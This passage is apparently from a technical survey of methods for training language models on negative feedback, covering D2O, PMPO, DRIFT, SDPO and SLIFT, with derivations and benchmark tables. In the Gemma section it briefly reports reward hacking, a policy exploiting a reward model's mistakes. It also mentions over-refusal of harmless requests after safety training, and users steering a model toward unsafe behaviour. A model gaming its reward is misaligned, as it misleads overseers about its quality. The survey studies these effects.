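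| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate over Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| No fresh answers during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.8% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same data | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| No answers from the model itself | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Own answers, but no moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

Without the model's own answers, the loss reduces to the NPO loss, up to a constant factor. Harmfulness still fell by 2.27 points, about 40% of the full method's improvement, so the model learned something from the labels on harmful answers alone.

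Without the moral instructions, nearly all of the gain disappeared, and harmfulness fell by only 0.27 points, far less than when the model's own answers were left out entirely. This follows from the equation for the average log-ratio. Alpaca often answers harmful requests harmfully, so an anchor made of its ordinary answers protects much of the behaviour that training is meant to remove. Such an anchor preserves good answers only if the model already gives mostly good answers to the prompts used.

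Fine-tuning on the instructed answers alone lowered harmfulness by 2.80 points, and training on harmful answers alone lowered it by 2.27. The sum, 5.07, is close to D2O's reduction of 5.63, so each source seems to have contributed about half. This division is rough because the fine-tuning runs used a learning rate 100 times higher and three passes over the data instead of one. Those settings may also explain why fine-tuning on instructed answers cut the MMLU score almost to the level of guessing.

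Duan and colleagues conclude that human negative labels matter more than human positive ones. Their evidence is that DPO with human-labelled harmful answers and instructed good ones reached −2.97, while DPO on pairs of Alpaca's answers ranked by GPT-3.5 reached only −0.73. But the two runs also used different good answers, and the better run had 11 times as many. A cleaner test, which the experiments don't include, would keep the instructed answers and replace the human-labelled harmful answers with Alpaca's ordinary, unlabelled ones. If that worked equally well, the human labels would be unnecessary.

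*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* cites D2O as a case where specifying what to avoid is enough. D2O's ablations contradict this. People labelled only harmful answers, but they also wrote 11 descriptions of good ones, and Alpaca could already follow them.

### The cost in helpfulness

D2O lowered Alpaca's helpfulness score from −11.86 to −13.17, about as much as DPO on the full dataset did. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because many of the test prompts ask for help with something harmful and a refusal is bound to look less helpful. But ordinary DPO on the same data left the score almost unchanged at −11.88, with a smaller safety gain. When D2O used few of the model's own answers, it reduced harmfulness but made the model considerably less helpful. Both scores improved as the number of these answers, K, increased to 9.

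Duan and colleagues also tested Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft that already had safety training. D2O barely changed its harmfulness score, from −14.93 to −15.13, and raised helpfulness from −4.02 to −2.16. Fine-tuning on the instructed answers alone did better on both, with −15.50 and −0.80. So for a model that was already fairly safe, the harmful answers added no measurable benefit on these scores. But for Qwen2-1.5B, which started without safety training, D2O lowered harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81 and reduced helpfulness only slightly, while fine-tuning on the instructed answers alone lowered harmfulness only to −0.71.

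In another run on Phi-3-mini, the researchers added higher-quality good answers, which the model produced by correcting its own responses and GPT-4o then filtered. Helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78, while harmfulness moved only from −15.13 to −15.35. The good answers thus supplied information about helpfulness that neither the harmful answers nor the moral instructions had provided.

### How far the results can be trusted

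The automatic judges are weak. The reward model for harmfulness matches human labels 70% of the time, and the one for helpfulness 74%. Both were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the same dataset that supplied D2O's harmful answers, so they may share its annotators' errors. GPT-4 is more independent, but it was instructed to prioritize harmlessness, so its win rates are a poor check on overall quality. A separate general-purpose reward model also ranked D2O first on Alpaca. But when Duan and colleagues halved β, harmfulness fell further, to −6.22, while the general score got worse.

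The experiments also don't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that training on PKU-SafeRLHF with either DPO or SafeDPO made models refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. But Kumar and colleagues used DPO on pairs filtered so that the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe, and their models refused at most 1.6% of the harmless requests in a standard test. Cleaner data may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and training settings. Nobody has reported such a test for D2O, and no independent group appears to have repeated the Alpaca experiment.

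Later work on related methods gives mixed support. In *Emergent Alignment* (2026), fine-tuning on good answers alone failed to steer a model away from misaligned behaviour. The method worked only when a DPO term also penalised the model's past misaligned answers. This fits D2O's finding that adding harmful answers helps beyond training on instructed ones alone. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), however, reports three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a one-billion-parameter Portuguese-language model from complying with harmful requests, including one with pairs the model had generated itself.

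Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the starting model's abilities. A small model may not produce good refusals even when told to, which makes its own answers a poor target. They note that a larger model could write the answers instead, but the small model would then learn good behaviour from the larger one.

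## Google DeepMind's PMPO: learning from rejected outputs close to a reference model

D2O combines a penalty on harmful answers with a hand-designed anchor. *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference* (2024), by Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead derives an anchor from the goal of training. The researchers rewrote the goal of producing successful outputs in terms of failures, and one of the resulting terms was a KL penalty, which serves as the anchor. Their method, preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (PMPO), can train on good outputs, bad outputs or both, without pairing them. It extends *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018), a reinforcement-learning method by several of the same researchers.

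### From success to the absence of failure

Suppose that each output y has some probability p(S | x, y) of success, such as a rater's approval. The goal is to maximise the policy's average success rate:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(S \mid x,y)\big]$$

PMPO does this in rounds, each with two steps. In one step, it works out a target distribution q, which contains the outputs that the reference model would produce if someone discarded all its failures. Let Z be the share of the reference model's outputs that fail. By Bayes' rule,

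$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(S \mid x,y)}{1-Z}$$

The other step trains the policy π to imitate q by maximising the average of log π over outputs from q. With labelled examples, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the successes, and the failures contribute nothing.

To use the failures, Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced the probability of success with one minus the probability of failure. Let t be the distribution of the reference model's failed outputs. The target is then everything the reference model produces minus the part that fails:

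$$q = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - Z\,t}{1-Z}$$

Imitating q therefore means maximising

$$\frac{1}{1-Z}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi] - Z\,\mathbb{E}_{t}[\log\pi]\Big)$$

The first average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. Multiplying the whole expression by (1 − Z)/Z does not move its maximum, and leaves

$$\max_\pi\; -\mathbb{E}_{t}[\log\pi] \;-\; \frac{1}{Z}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

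The first term lowers the probability of rejected outputs, as gradient ascent does. The second is a KL penalty with weight 1/Z.

This weight differs between prompts, so for simplicity Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced it with a single constant, β. They also added a term for good outputs where these are available:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

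Setting α to 0 gives negative-only training.

### How strong the penalty has to be

Suppose a reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If raters always reject A and never reject B or C, Z is 0.6 and the derivation gives a KL weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

For any KL weight β, the objective is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the policy's probabilities for the three answers. Each answer's coefficient is β times its probability under the reference model, minus its share of the rejections. If no coefficient is negative, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its coefficient.

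| KL weight | Coefficients of A, B and C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0, 0.50, 0.17 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| 1.2 | −0.28, 0.36, 0.12 | none |

At 1.67, training removes A and multiplies the other two probabilities by 2.5. At 2, the penalty is stronger than necessary, and A keeps a probability of one fifth.

At 1.2, A's coefficient is negative, so the objective keeps improving as long as training lowers A's probability, as with gradient ascent. If each answer has its own logit, probability concentrates as it does in unlearning, so the policy eventually stops answering C too and always answers B.

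In general, β must be at least as large as the ratio between an output's share of the rejections and its probability under the reference model. For an output that raters always reject, this ratio is 1/Z. It can never be less than 1, and it grows as bad outputs become rarer:

| Bad outputs before training | KL weight that removes them exactly | Bad outputs left with a weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 90% |
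| 60% | 1.67 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 10% | 10 | no optimum |

If an assistant answers a given prompt badly 2% of the time, the exact weight would be 50. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that prompts with few bad outputs need a stronger penalty to keep the good ones. They use one constant for all prompts, accepting that a weight suited to hard prompts may be too weak for easy ones.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The penalty most common in reinforcement learning, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's outputs, while PMPO's averages over the reference model's. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that PMPO's direction penalises a policy for giving too little probability to outputs the reference model would write, while the other direction discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. In the example, the common penalty for removing A completely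 is only 0.92, but the rejection term's reward for doing so has no limit, so no KL weight would be large enough to create an optimum.

### Redistributing what the reference model already had

B was three times as likely as C before training, and it still is after A is removed. Rejecting A provides no information about which of the other two is better. Even if C were excellent and B mediocre, the policy would still produce B more often. An answer that the reference model never gives would still have zero probability.

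*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that as negative feedback eliminates wrong answers, probability concentrates on the correct ones. In PMPO, this happens only if raters reject nearly all the wrong answers and the reference model gives the correct ones some probability. If raters miss that C is also wrong, training raises its probability from 10% to 25%.

With the exact KL weight and a label on every output, training on rejections has the same optimum as fine-tuning on the outputs that nobody rejected, because one objective is a rewritten form of the other. So the model's information about good outputs comes from the reference model and the assumption that an output is good if raters don't reject it. D2O's anchor has a similar limitation when it consists of the model's ordinary answers.

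Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest that PMPO could help with difficult code and mathematics tasks where all of the model's sampled attempts fail. It could help only if the model would succeed in some unsampled attempts. If every possible output fails equally often, the rejected outputs have the same distribution as the reference model's outputs, and for any β above 1 the best policy is the reference model.

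Repeated rounds can achieve much more than one. If each round removes the worse half of the outputs and the resulting policy becomes the next reference model, the probability of every surviving output doubles each time. An output that started at one in 1,000 could dominate after ten rounds, because ten doublings multiply its probability by 1,024. But someone has to judge new outputs in every round.

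### Control tasks

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO on mathematical functions with known optima. At each step the policy proposed four points, and the method labelled the better two accepted and the worse two rejected. The reference model was an older copy of the policy, refreshed every 100 steps. The policy moved to the optimum even when it learned only from the rejected points.

They then ran experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as making a humanoid figure stand, walk and run. The policy proposed four actions in each situation. A separate network, trained to predict future reward, ranked the actions, and the lower two counted as rejected. The researchers tried KL weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.

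Training on accepted actions alone worked about equally well at every KL weight. Training on rejected actions alone was very sensitive to the KL weight, needed a value above 1, and could collapse quickly without any KL penalty. With both kinds of action and α = 0.5, the best results across all tasks required a KL weight above 0.5. This fits the analysis, because halving the weight on rejections also halves the KL penalty needed to balance them.

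The paper's later conference version, *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, likewise gives 1 as the minimum KL weight for negative-only training, but this minimum is not safe in general. When half of the actions count as rejected, the exact weight is 2, the highest value in the experiment. Weights between 1 and 2 may have worked because the method kept replacing the reference model before the policy could move far from it. Ranking also keeps the rejected share at one half however good the policy becomes. With absolute labels of good and bad, that share would shrink as the policy improved, and the KL weight would have to rise.

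### Robot stacking

The next experiment used a fixed dataset, which is closer to a log of past feedback. In the simulated task, a robot arm stacks coloured blocks using cameras and the arm's own sensors. Abdolmaleki and colleagues took 140,000 recorded attempts from an earlier training run. They trained a network on all of them to predict reward, then used it to label each action in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted or rejected. No action was paired with an alternative for comparison.

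| Training signals | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all 140,000 attempts | 24 |
| Imitation and accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation and rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The imitation term replaces the KL penalty. PMPO's KL divergence averages over the reference model's behaviour, so it can be estimated from recordings of that behaviour without knowing the reference model's probabilities. A KL penalty in the usual direction could not be estimated this way.

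Imitation alone did poorly because many of the recorded attempts were bad. Adding the accepted actions hardly helped because the first 40,000 attempts contained few of them and the bad attempts stayed in the data. Adding the rejected actions cancelled the imitation of bad behaviour and more than tripled the reward.

The result of 77 is strong evidence that negative labels can be valuable, but the policy learned much of how to stack blocks by imitating unlabeled successful actions in the recordings, including those in the 100,000 later attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the dataset to produce a strong effect, which may be smaller in more natural settings. The best result, 93, still required the accepted actions.

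### Gemma 2B

For the language experiment, the researchers started from the pretrained version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They used 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection that Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched for complaints, but used none of the complaints. For each prompt, the current model wrote four new answers. A reward model trained on human preferences ranked them, and the method labelled the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. One pass over the prompts took about 4,000 updates, each using 128 prompts.

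The model's reward rose whether it learned from accepted answers, rejected answers or both. It rose fastest with both, which did about as well as DPO trained on the best and worst of every four answers. Training on rejected answers alone again worked only with a KL weight above 1.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained on both signals beat the original Gemma. The original is a weak baseline because it had not yet been trained as an assistant. The trained model's win rate dropped somewhat later in training, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. PMPO's derivation takes the labels as given, so it does not protect against this. When the reward model overrates a certain kind of bad answer, that answer is not rejected and gains probability, as C does when raters overlook its faults.

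The experiment shows that a language model can learn from rejections alone, but the conditions were favourable. The rejected answers were the worse two of four fresh samples, so on a prompt that the model handled well, a rejected answer might be perfectly good. Every answer was labelled, by a reward model that had itself learned from comparisons between better and worse answers.

### Estimating the KL penalty

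Negative-only training with PMPO also depends on a good estimate of the KL divergence, which the conference version lists as the method's limitation. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible answer. A simpler method is to sample some answers from one model and average their log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is correct on average but noisy, and that it can be negative although the true divergence never is.

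If the policy's probabilities for the three answers A, B and C have reached (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), its KL divergence from the reference model, in PMPO's direction, is 0.38. An estimate based on one sample from the reference model is 1.10 if the sample is A and −0.69 if it is B or C. The reference model samples B or C 40% of the time, so 40% of these estimates are negative.

For Gemma, Abdolmaleki and colleagues sampled whole answers from the reference model but compared the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, including tokens not in the sampled answer. Amini and colleagues prove that an estimate of this kind is also correct on average and never noisier than the simple one. When they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, the estimate made training more stable and more often gave the best available reward for a given distance from the reference model.

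### Old complaints instead of fresh samples

The derivation assumes that the rejected outputs come from the reference model, but a log of complaints may come from an older model or over-represent the faults that annoy users most. Suppose 20% of the complaints about a prompt concern one answer, which the current model gives only 1% of the time. The KL weight would then have to be at least 20 to prevent the runaway push seen with A.

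Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) observed such a runaway in practice in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They sampled answers to school mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B and trained the model on both the correct and incorrect ones, without a KL penalty or fresh samples. The simplest policy-gradient method improved accuracy at first, but accuracy collapsed as the policy moved away from the model that had generated the answers. By the end, most of the policy's output was degenerate.

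Le Roux and colleagues argue that a strong enough pull towards the sampling model prevents collapse only by discarding some or all of the information in the negatives. Their method, TOPR, has no KL penalty. It multiplies the push on each bad answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability, capped at 1, so the push fades as the answer becomes rare. TOPR stayed stable and reached substantially higher accuracy than training on correct answers alone. It worked best when correct answers had only 10 to 20% of the total weight, far less than KTO's rule of at least half.

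Other work on learning from old samples gives more weight to the good ones. Arnal et al. (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that training can safely use both kinds of feedback on fresh samples but should rely more on successes when the samples come from another policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) argues that another policy's failures are not especially useful to learn from, and shows that penalising them less amounts to imitating that policy. TOPR's results suggest that old failures can still be useful if their influence fades quickly enough.

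*Dreamer 4*, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from recorded games, shows how much fresh samples help. It practised inside a learned simulation, which let it try new actions without playing the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that the agent was trained using PMPO, with the same total weight on good actions as on bad ones, however many there were of each. The KL penalty was switched back to the usual direction and given a weight of only 0.3. With these settings, training on a fixed log of bad actions could keep lowering their probabilities without limit, but fresh samples seldom include actions that have already become unlikely. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, though it did so in only 0.7% of games. Practice in the simulation improved on imitation, but the experiments do not isolate PMPO's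 contribution.

Complaint logs also make the KL weight hard to set, because the correct weight depends on how many outputs are bad, and the logs record only those that users report. In the earlier case, one answer in ten is bad and users flag one in fifty of the bad answers. The correct weight is 10, which would remove the bad answers if the flags were a random sample of them. A developer who treats every unflagged answer as good would calculate Z as 0.2% and set the weight to 500. The share of bad answers would then fall only from 10% to 9.8%. The developer therefore needs an outside estimate of the true failure rate.

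## DRIFT: training on complaints in ChatGPT conversations

Complaint logs are often about a different model from the one being trained. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on complaints that users had written to ChatGPT. Their method, Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training (DRIFT), builds DPO pairs in which the rejected answer is the ChatGPT reply that a user complained about, and the model being trained writes the preferred answer.

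### How GPT-4 labelled the conversations

The complaints come from WildFeedback (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a labelled version of WildChat. GPT-4 checked every user message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Thanks and praise count as satisfaction. Pointing out a factual error, asking for a revision, or objecting to the style or to missing detail counts as dissatisfaction. Both lists derive from an earlier system in which GPT-4 studied conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

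Wang and colleagues counted 88,920 separate conversations, of which 11.96% had a dissatisfied label and 5.04% a satisfied one. Shi and colleagues' own count of 148,715 conversations gives lower shares, 9.1% and 3.7%, but nearly the same ratio. As with the complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the skew depends partly on whether a request for a revision counts as dissatisfaction.

Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, the label DRIFT depends on. Human annotators agreed with one another about as well as they did with GPT-4, so complaints seem hard for anyone to recognise reliably.

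### The training loop

The first stage used 491 conversations in which a user complained about one reply and was satisfied with the revised one. Wang and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO, which means that DRIFT as a whole is not negative-only training. The second stage repeats four steps on the conversations that contain a complaint:

1. Take the ChatGPT reply that drew the complaint as the rejected answer.
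2. Have the current model write a new reply. Its prompt contains the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve on the earlier reply.
3. Take this new reply as the preferred answer, without checking it.
4. Train with DPO for one pass over the pairs, then start again with the updated model.

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with two other methods that use the model's own replies, both starting from the same first stage. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) reverses DRIFT's roles by preferring the ChatGPT reply that satisfied a user and rejecting the model's own reply, so it can use only the scarcer satisfied conversations. In iterative DPO, the current model writes both answers, but it receives the complaint and the instruction to improve only when writing the preferred one.

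### The argument about gradients

Wang and colleagues argue that DRIFT keeps the two answers in a pair different enough to learn from. With s for β times the gap between the two log-ratios, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-s)\,(g_l - g_w)$$

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. This gradient can vanish in two ways. The factor σ(−s) shrinks once the model has separated the pair, from 0.5 at s = 0 to 0.05 at s = 3. The bracket shrinks when the two answers are nearly the same, and if they are identical it is zero. A method that draws both answers from one improving model risks the second problem. In DRIFT, the rejected answer stays as ChatGPT wrote it, while the preferred answer is new in every round.

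The formal result is a lower bound on the average size of the gradient. If σ(−s) is at least τ in a share p of the pairs, and the bracket has an average size of at least Δ in those pairs, the bound is βτpΔ. With β = 0.1, τ = 0.4, p = 0.5 and Δ = 1, that is 0.02. The bound follows directly from these conditions, and the proof does not show that DRIFT's pairs meet them. The bound also applies only to the size of separate updates, which can still cancel when they point in opposite directions.

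According to a second theorem, a small training step improves the true quality of the answers. The theorem assumes that the preferred answer really is better in some share of the pairs, and that the updates on those pairs point towards higher quality. It doesn't show that a model's unchecked replies meet these conditions in practice.

For SPIN, Wang and colleagues prove that the average update can shrink toward zero once the model reproduces the replies that satisfied users, because preferred and rejected answers then come from the same distribution. This doesn't explain why SPIN's models became much worse in the first round, since a shrinking update would leave a model roughly as it is.

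### Results

Wang and colleagues tested the models on WildBench and AlpacaEval2. WildBench's tasks come from the same WildChat collection as the training data. In AlpacaEval2, a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed version of GPT-4. The scores below are from the second round. The smaller dataset has about 4,000 examples, matching the number of satisfied replies available to SPIN. The larger one uses all roughly 11,000 complaints.

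| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval2, 7B | AlpacaEval2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 37.7% | 36.7% |
| First stage only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.7% | 40.3% |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Iterative DPO, 4,000 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 41.2% | 48.3% |
| DRIFT, 4,000 | 51.1 | 57.6 | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Iterative DPO, 11,000 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| DRIFT, 11,000 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 46.6% | 45.3% |

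DRIFT improved on the original models in every comparison and beat iterative DPO in all but one, AlpacaEval2 for the 14B model with 4,000 examples. Performance did not collapse in a longer run, where the 7B model's WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and was 51.2 in the fifth. When the number of complaints nearly tripled, WildBench scores rose by less than a point and the 14B model's AlpacaEval2 score fell, so the extra complaints helped much less than the argument from abundance would suggest.

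Some of the gain on AlpacaEval2 came from longer answers. On WildBench, DRIFT's answers were about 10% longer than the original model's at 7B and 22% longer at 14B. On AlpacaEval2's length-corrected score, the 7B model rose from 39.7% to 42.1% in the first stage and reached only 42.7% after two rounds on all the complaints. The 14B model rose from 43.6% to 45.8% and then fell to 44.9%. Length is less likely to explain DRIFT's lead over iterative DPO on WildBench at 7B, because the two methods' answers were similar in length there.

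Gemma-3-12B, a stronger starting model from Google, gained less. Its WildBench score rose from 60.8 to 61.7 in the first round and fell to 60.9 in the second.

Wang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers per prompt from each method and mapped them by meaning. DRIFT's answers covered more of the high-reward area than those of SPIN or iterative DPO. The comparison left out the original model, so it doesn't show whether DRIFT narrowed that model's range. That would have been useful to know, because Ren and Sutherland found that penalising another model's replies concentrates probability on a few outputs.

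### What produced the gains

Before training on complaints alone, DRIFT has a first stage that uses 491 pairs in which a user's reaction identified the good reply as well as the bad one. At 7B, these pairs account for 5.0 points of the headline 9.0-point gain on AlpacaEval2, but only 0.4 of the 3.0 points gained on WildBench.

The rest may be due more to ChatGPT's age than to its users' complaints. WildChat's replies come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. On WildBench, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 30.0, far below the 48.7 that Qwen2.5-7B scores before further training. SPIN trains the model towards such replies and away from its own, which would explain SPIN's decline better than a fading gradient does. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged replies in WildFeedback lowered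 its length-corrected AlpacaEval2 score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

DRIFT does the reverse, so it might work with any replies from an older model, whether or not a user had objected to them. *DRIFT* includes no run with randomly chosen ChatGPT replies as the rejected answers. The nearest evidence is in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, where a stronger model wrote new replies to old requests and a reward model compared them with the originals. The new reply won 86% of the time when the user had complained about the original and 88% of the time on randomly chosen turns.

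Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's grades replace users' reactions. After two rounds, the 14B model scored 59.3 on WildBench and 48.9% on AlpacaEval2, slightly better than with real complaints. The 7B model did somewhat worse, scoring 50.3 and 40.5%. User complaints are evidently one of several ways to find a suitable rejected answer.

### Whether the wording of the complaint mattered

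DRIFT shows the model the user's complaint when it writes the preferred reply, so the complaint's wording, which a thumbs-down lacks, could determine how training changes the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the earlier reply, the complaint and the instruction to improve from the prompt. After two rounds, the 7B model scored 51.0 on WildBench without them, compared with 51.7 with them, and 45.5% on AlpacaEval2, compared with 46.6%. After one round, it scored higher on both benchmarks without them.

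Iterative DPO provides another test, because its preferred and rejected answers come from the same model and differ only in whether the model saw the complaint and the instruction. With all the complaints, its WildBench score at 7B fell to 46.2, below the first stage's 49.1. It scored 49.7 when neither prompt contained the complaint.

GPT-4 needed the users' words to find the bad replies, but on these benchmarks those words added little to what Qwen learned from the pairs. A thumbs-down on the same ChatGPT replies might have worked about as well. The information about good answers came mostly from Qwen, whose ordinary replies were already better than many of ChatGPT's. In the D2O experiment, by contrast, Alpaca's ordinary replies worked poorly as the preferred replies.

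However, the benchmarks may be poor at detecting what a complaint contributes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, then selected cases from real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judge, preferred that revision in 34% of cases when a large model had written both, and in 54% when a small one had. The selection is uncertain because the automatic check for whether a real problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24).

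In a cleaner experiment from the same study, Gemini-3-Flash inserted one error into each of a set of good answers, such as a reversed condition in code. Two models then tried to repair the answers with different amounts of help. The check agreed well with annotators in this experiment (0.81).

| Feedback given to the model | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
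| "There is a problem" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys, gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. The smaller model gained far more from the wording of the correction than the larger one, which found most of the errors on its own. The models revised their answers without any training, so the percentages do not measure how much a model would retain.

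### When the new reply is also bad

DRIFT assumes that a new reply is better than the one that drew the complaint. If a user objects to a wrong date and the model can't produce the right one, it may write another wrong date, and DPO will make that error more likely. The same date is then more likely to appear in the next round, again as the preferred answer. If new replies are better in 60% of pairs and worse in 40%, and all pairs count equally, the harmful updates offset two thirds of the useful ones.

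Shi and colleagues had already measured how often such replies fail. They summarised what each user wanted and gave the summary to the model that wrote the preferred answer. GPT-4's answers matched the user's wishes over 70% of the time, but three smaller models, including the 7B version of Qwen 2, succeeded only about half the time. Shi and colleagues discarded the smaller models' failures before training, a step that DRIFT omits. Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, had similar trouble in the real conversations studied by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. It fixed the problem in 53% of cases when given the feedback and 26% without it.

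DRIFT's scores can hold steady despite these failure rates because a reply that ignores the complaint can still be better written than ChatGPT's, and better-written replies score higher on benchmarks of general quality. These benchmarks do not measure whether the model stopped making the mistakes users reported, and Wang and colleagues did not test this separately.

If a user complains about a justified refusal, DRIFT treats the refusal as the rejected answer. Shi and colleagues tried to limit such cases by telling the model that its preferred answer should be safe. Wang and colleagues tested their trained models on harmful requests and found no clear increase in successful attacks or toxic text.

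### Training on the follow-up message itself

Kleine Buening and colleagues found a way to use the complaint without generating a new reply. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), runs the model twice over the logged answer, once with the original conversation and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token the method computes

$$A = \log p_{\text{hint}} - \log p_{\text{plain}}$$

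where the two terms use the token's probability with and without the hint. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive value and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. If the complaint is "too casual for a work email", the probability of opening with "Hey" might fall from 20% to 5%, which gives a value of −1.4. Most other words keep roughly the same probability and are left alone, whereas DPO penalises the rejected reply as a whole.

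In this method, the direction of training depends on how the model interprets the wording of the user's next message. When that message is unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic question, the values stay close to zero and training changes little. A bare "wrong" would probably also change little, because it doesn't indicate which tokens are at fault.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval2 score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on a set of difficult mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised the AlpacaEval2 score less, to 50.7%, and lowered the score on the difficult prompts to 13.4. Selecting conversations that contain feedback therefore helped. The method cannot distinguish honest from hostile users, and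 the researchers warn that people could use follow-up messages to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

Another difficulty is that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that doesn't mean everyone who asks for a pasta recipe wants a vegan one. An automatic filter in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study classified only 47.9% of real feedback as applicable to everyone who asks the same question. DRIFT doesn't make this distinction, so it treats the original pasta recipe as a rejected response, just as it does an answer with a factual error.

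*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of complaint before training. Its system, SLIFT, has the model split each follow-up message into parts and compare each part with the original request. In a set of real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the parts as corrections that any valid answer would need, 43% as optional preferences and 38% as unusable. One add-on to the model, anchored by a KL penalty, learns the corrections as default behaviour. A second add-on checks each finished answer to determine whether an optional preference applies.

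This raised a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, by 3.8 points. The model's win rate against the logged GPT replies rose by only 1.1 points. When Li and colleagues used corrections and preferences together to train a single add-on, the IFEval score was 2.1 points lower than with the full system. They attribute the modest results on real conversations partly to the feedback, which was relevant, specific and possible to act on for only 50% of the tasks, compared with 97% when a language model played the user.

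## Mathematical reasoning: training on wrong answers only

Mathematics problems with known solutions provide close to ideal conditions for negative-only training. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the known one. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nearly every answer gets a reliable label, which chatbot logs lack. The program can also label thousands of new answers in every round, so the mistakes come from the current model instead of an older one.

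### Measuring accuracy and variety

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it for one problem, researchers sample n attempts, count the c right ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%.

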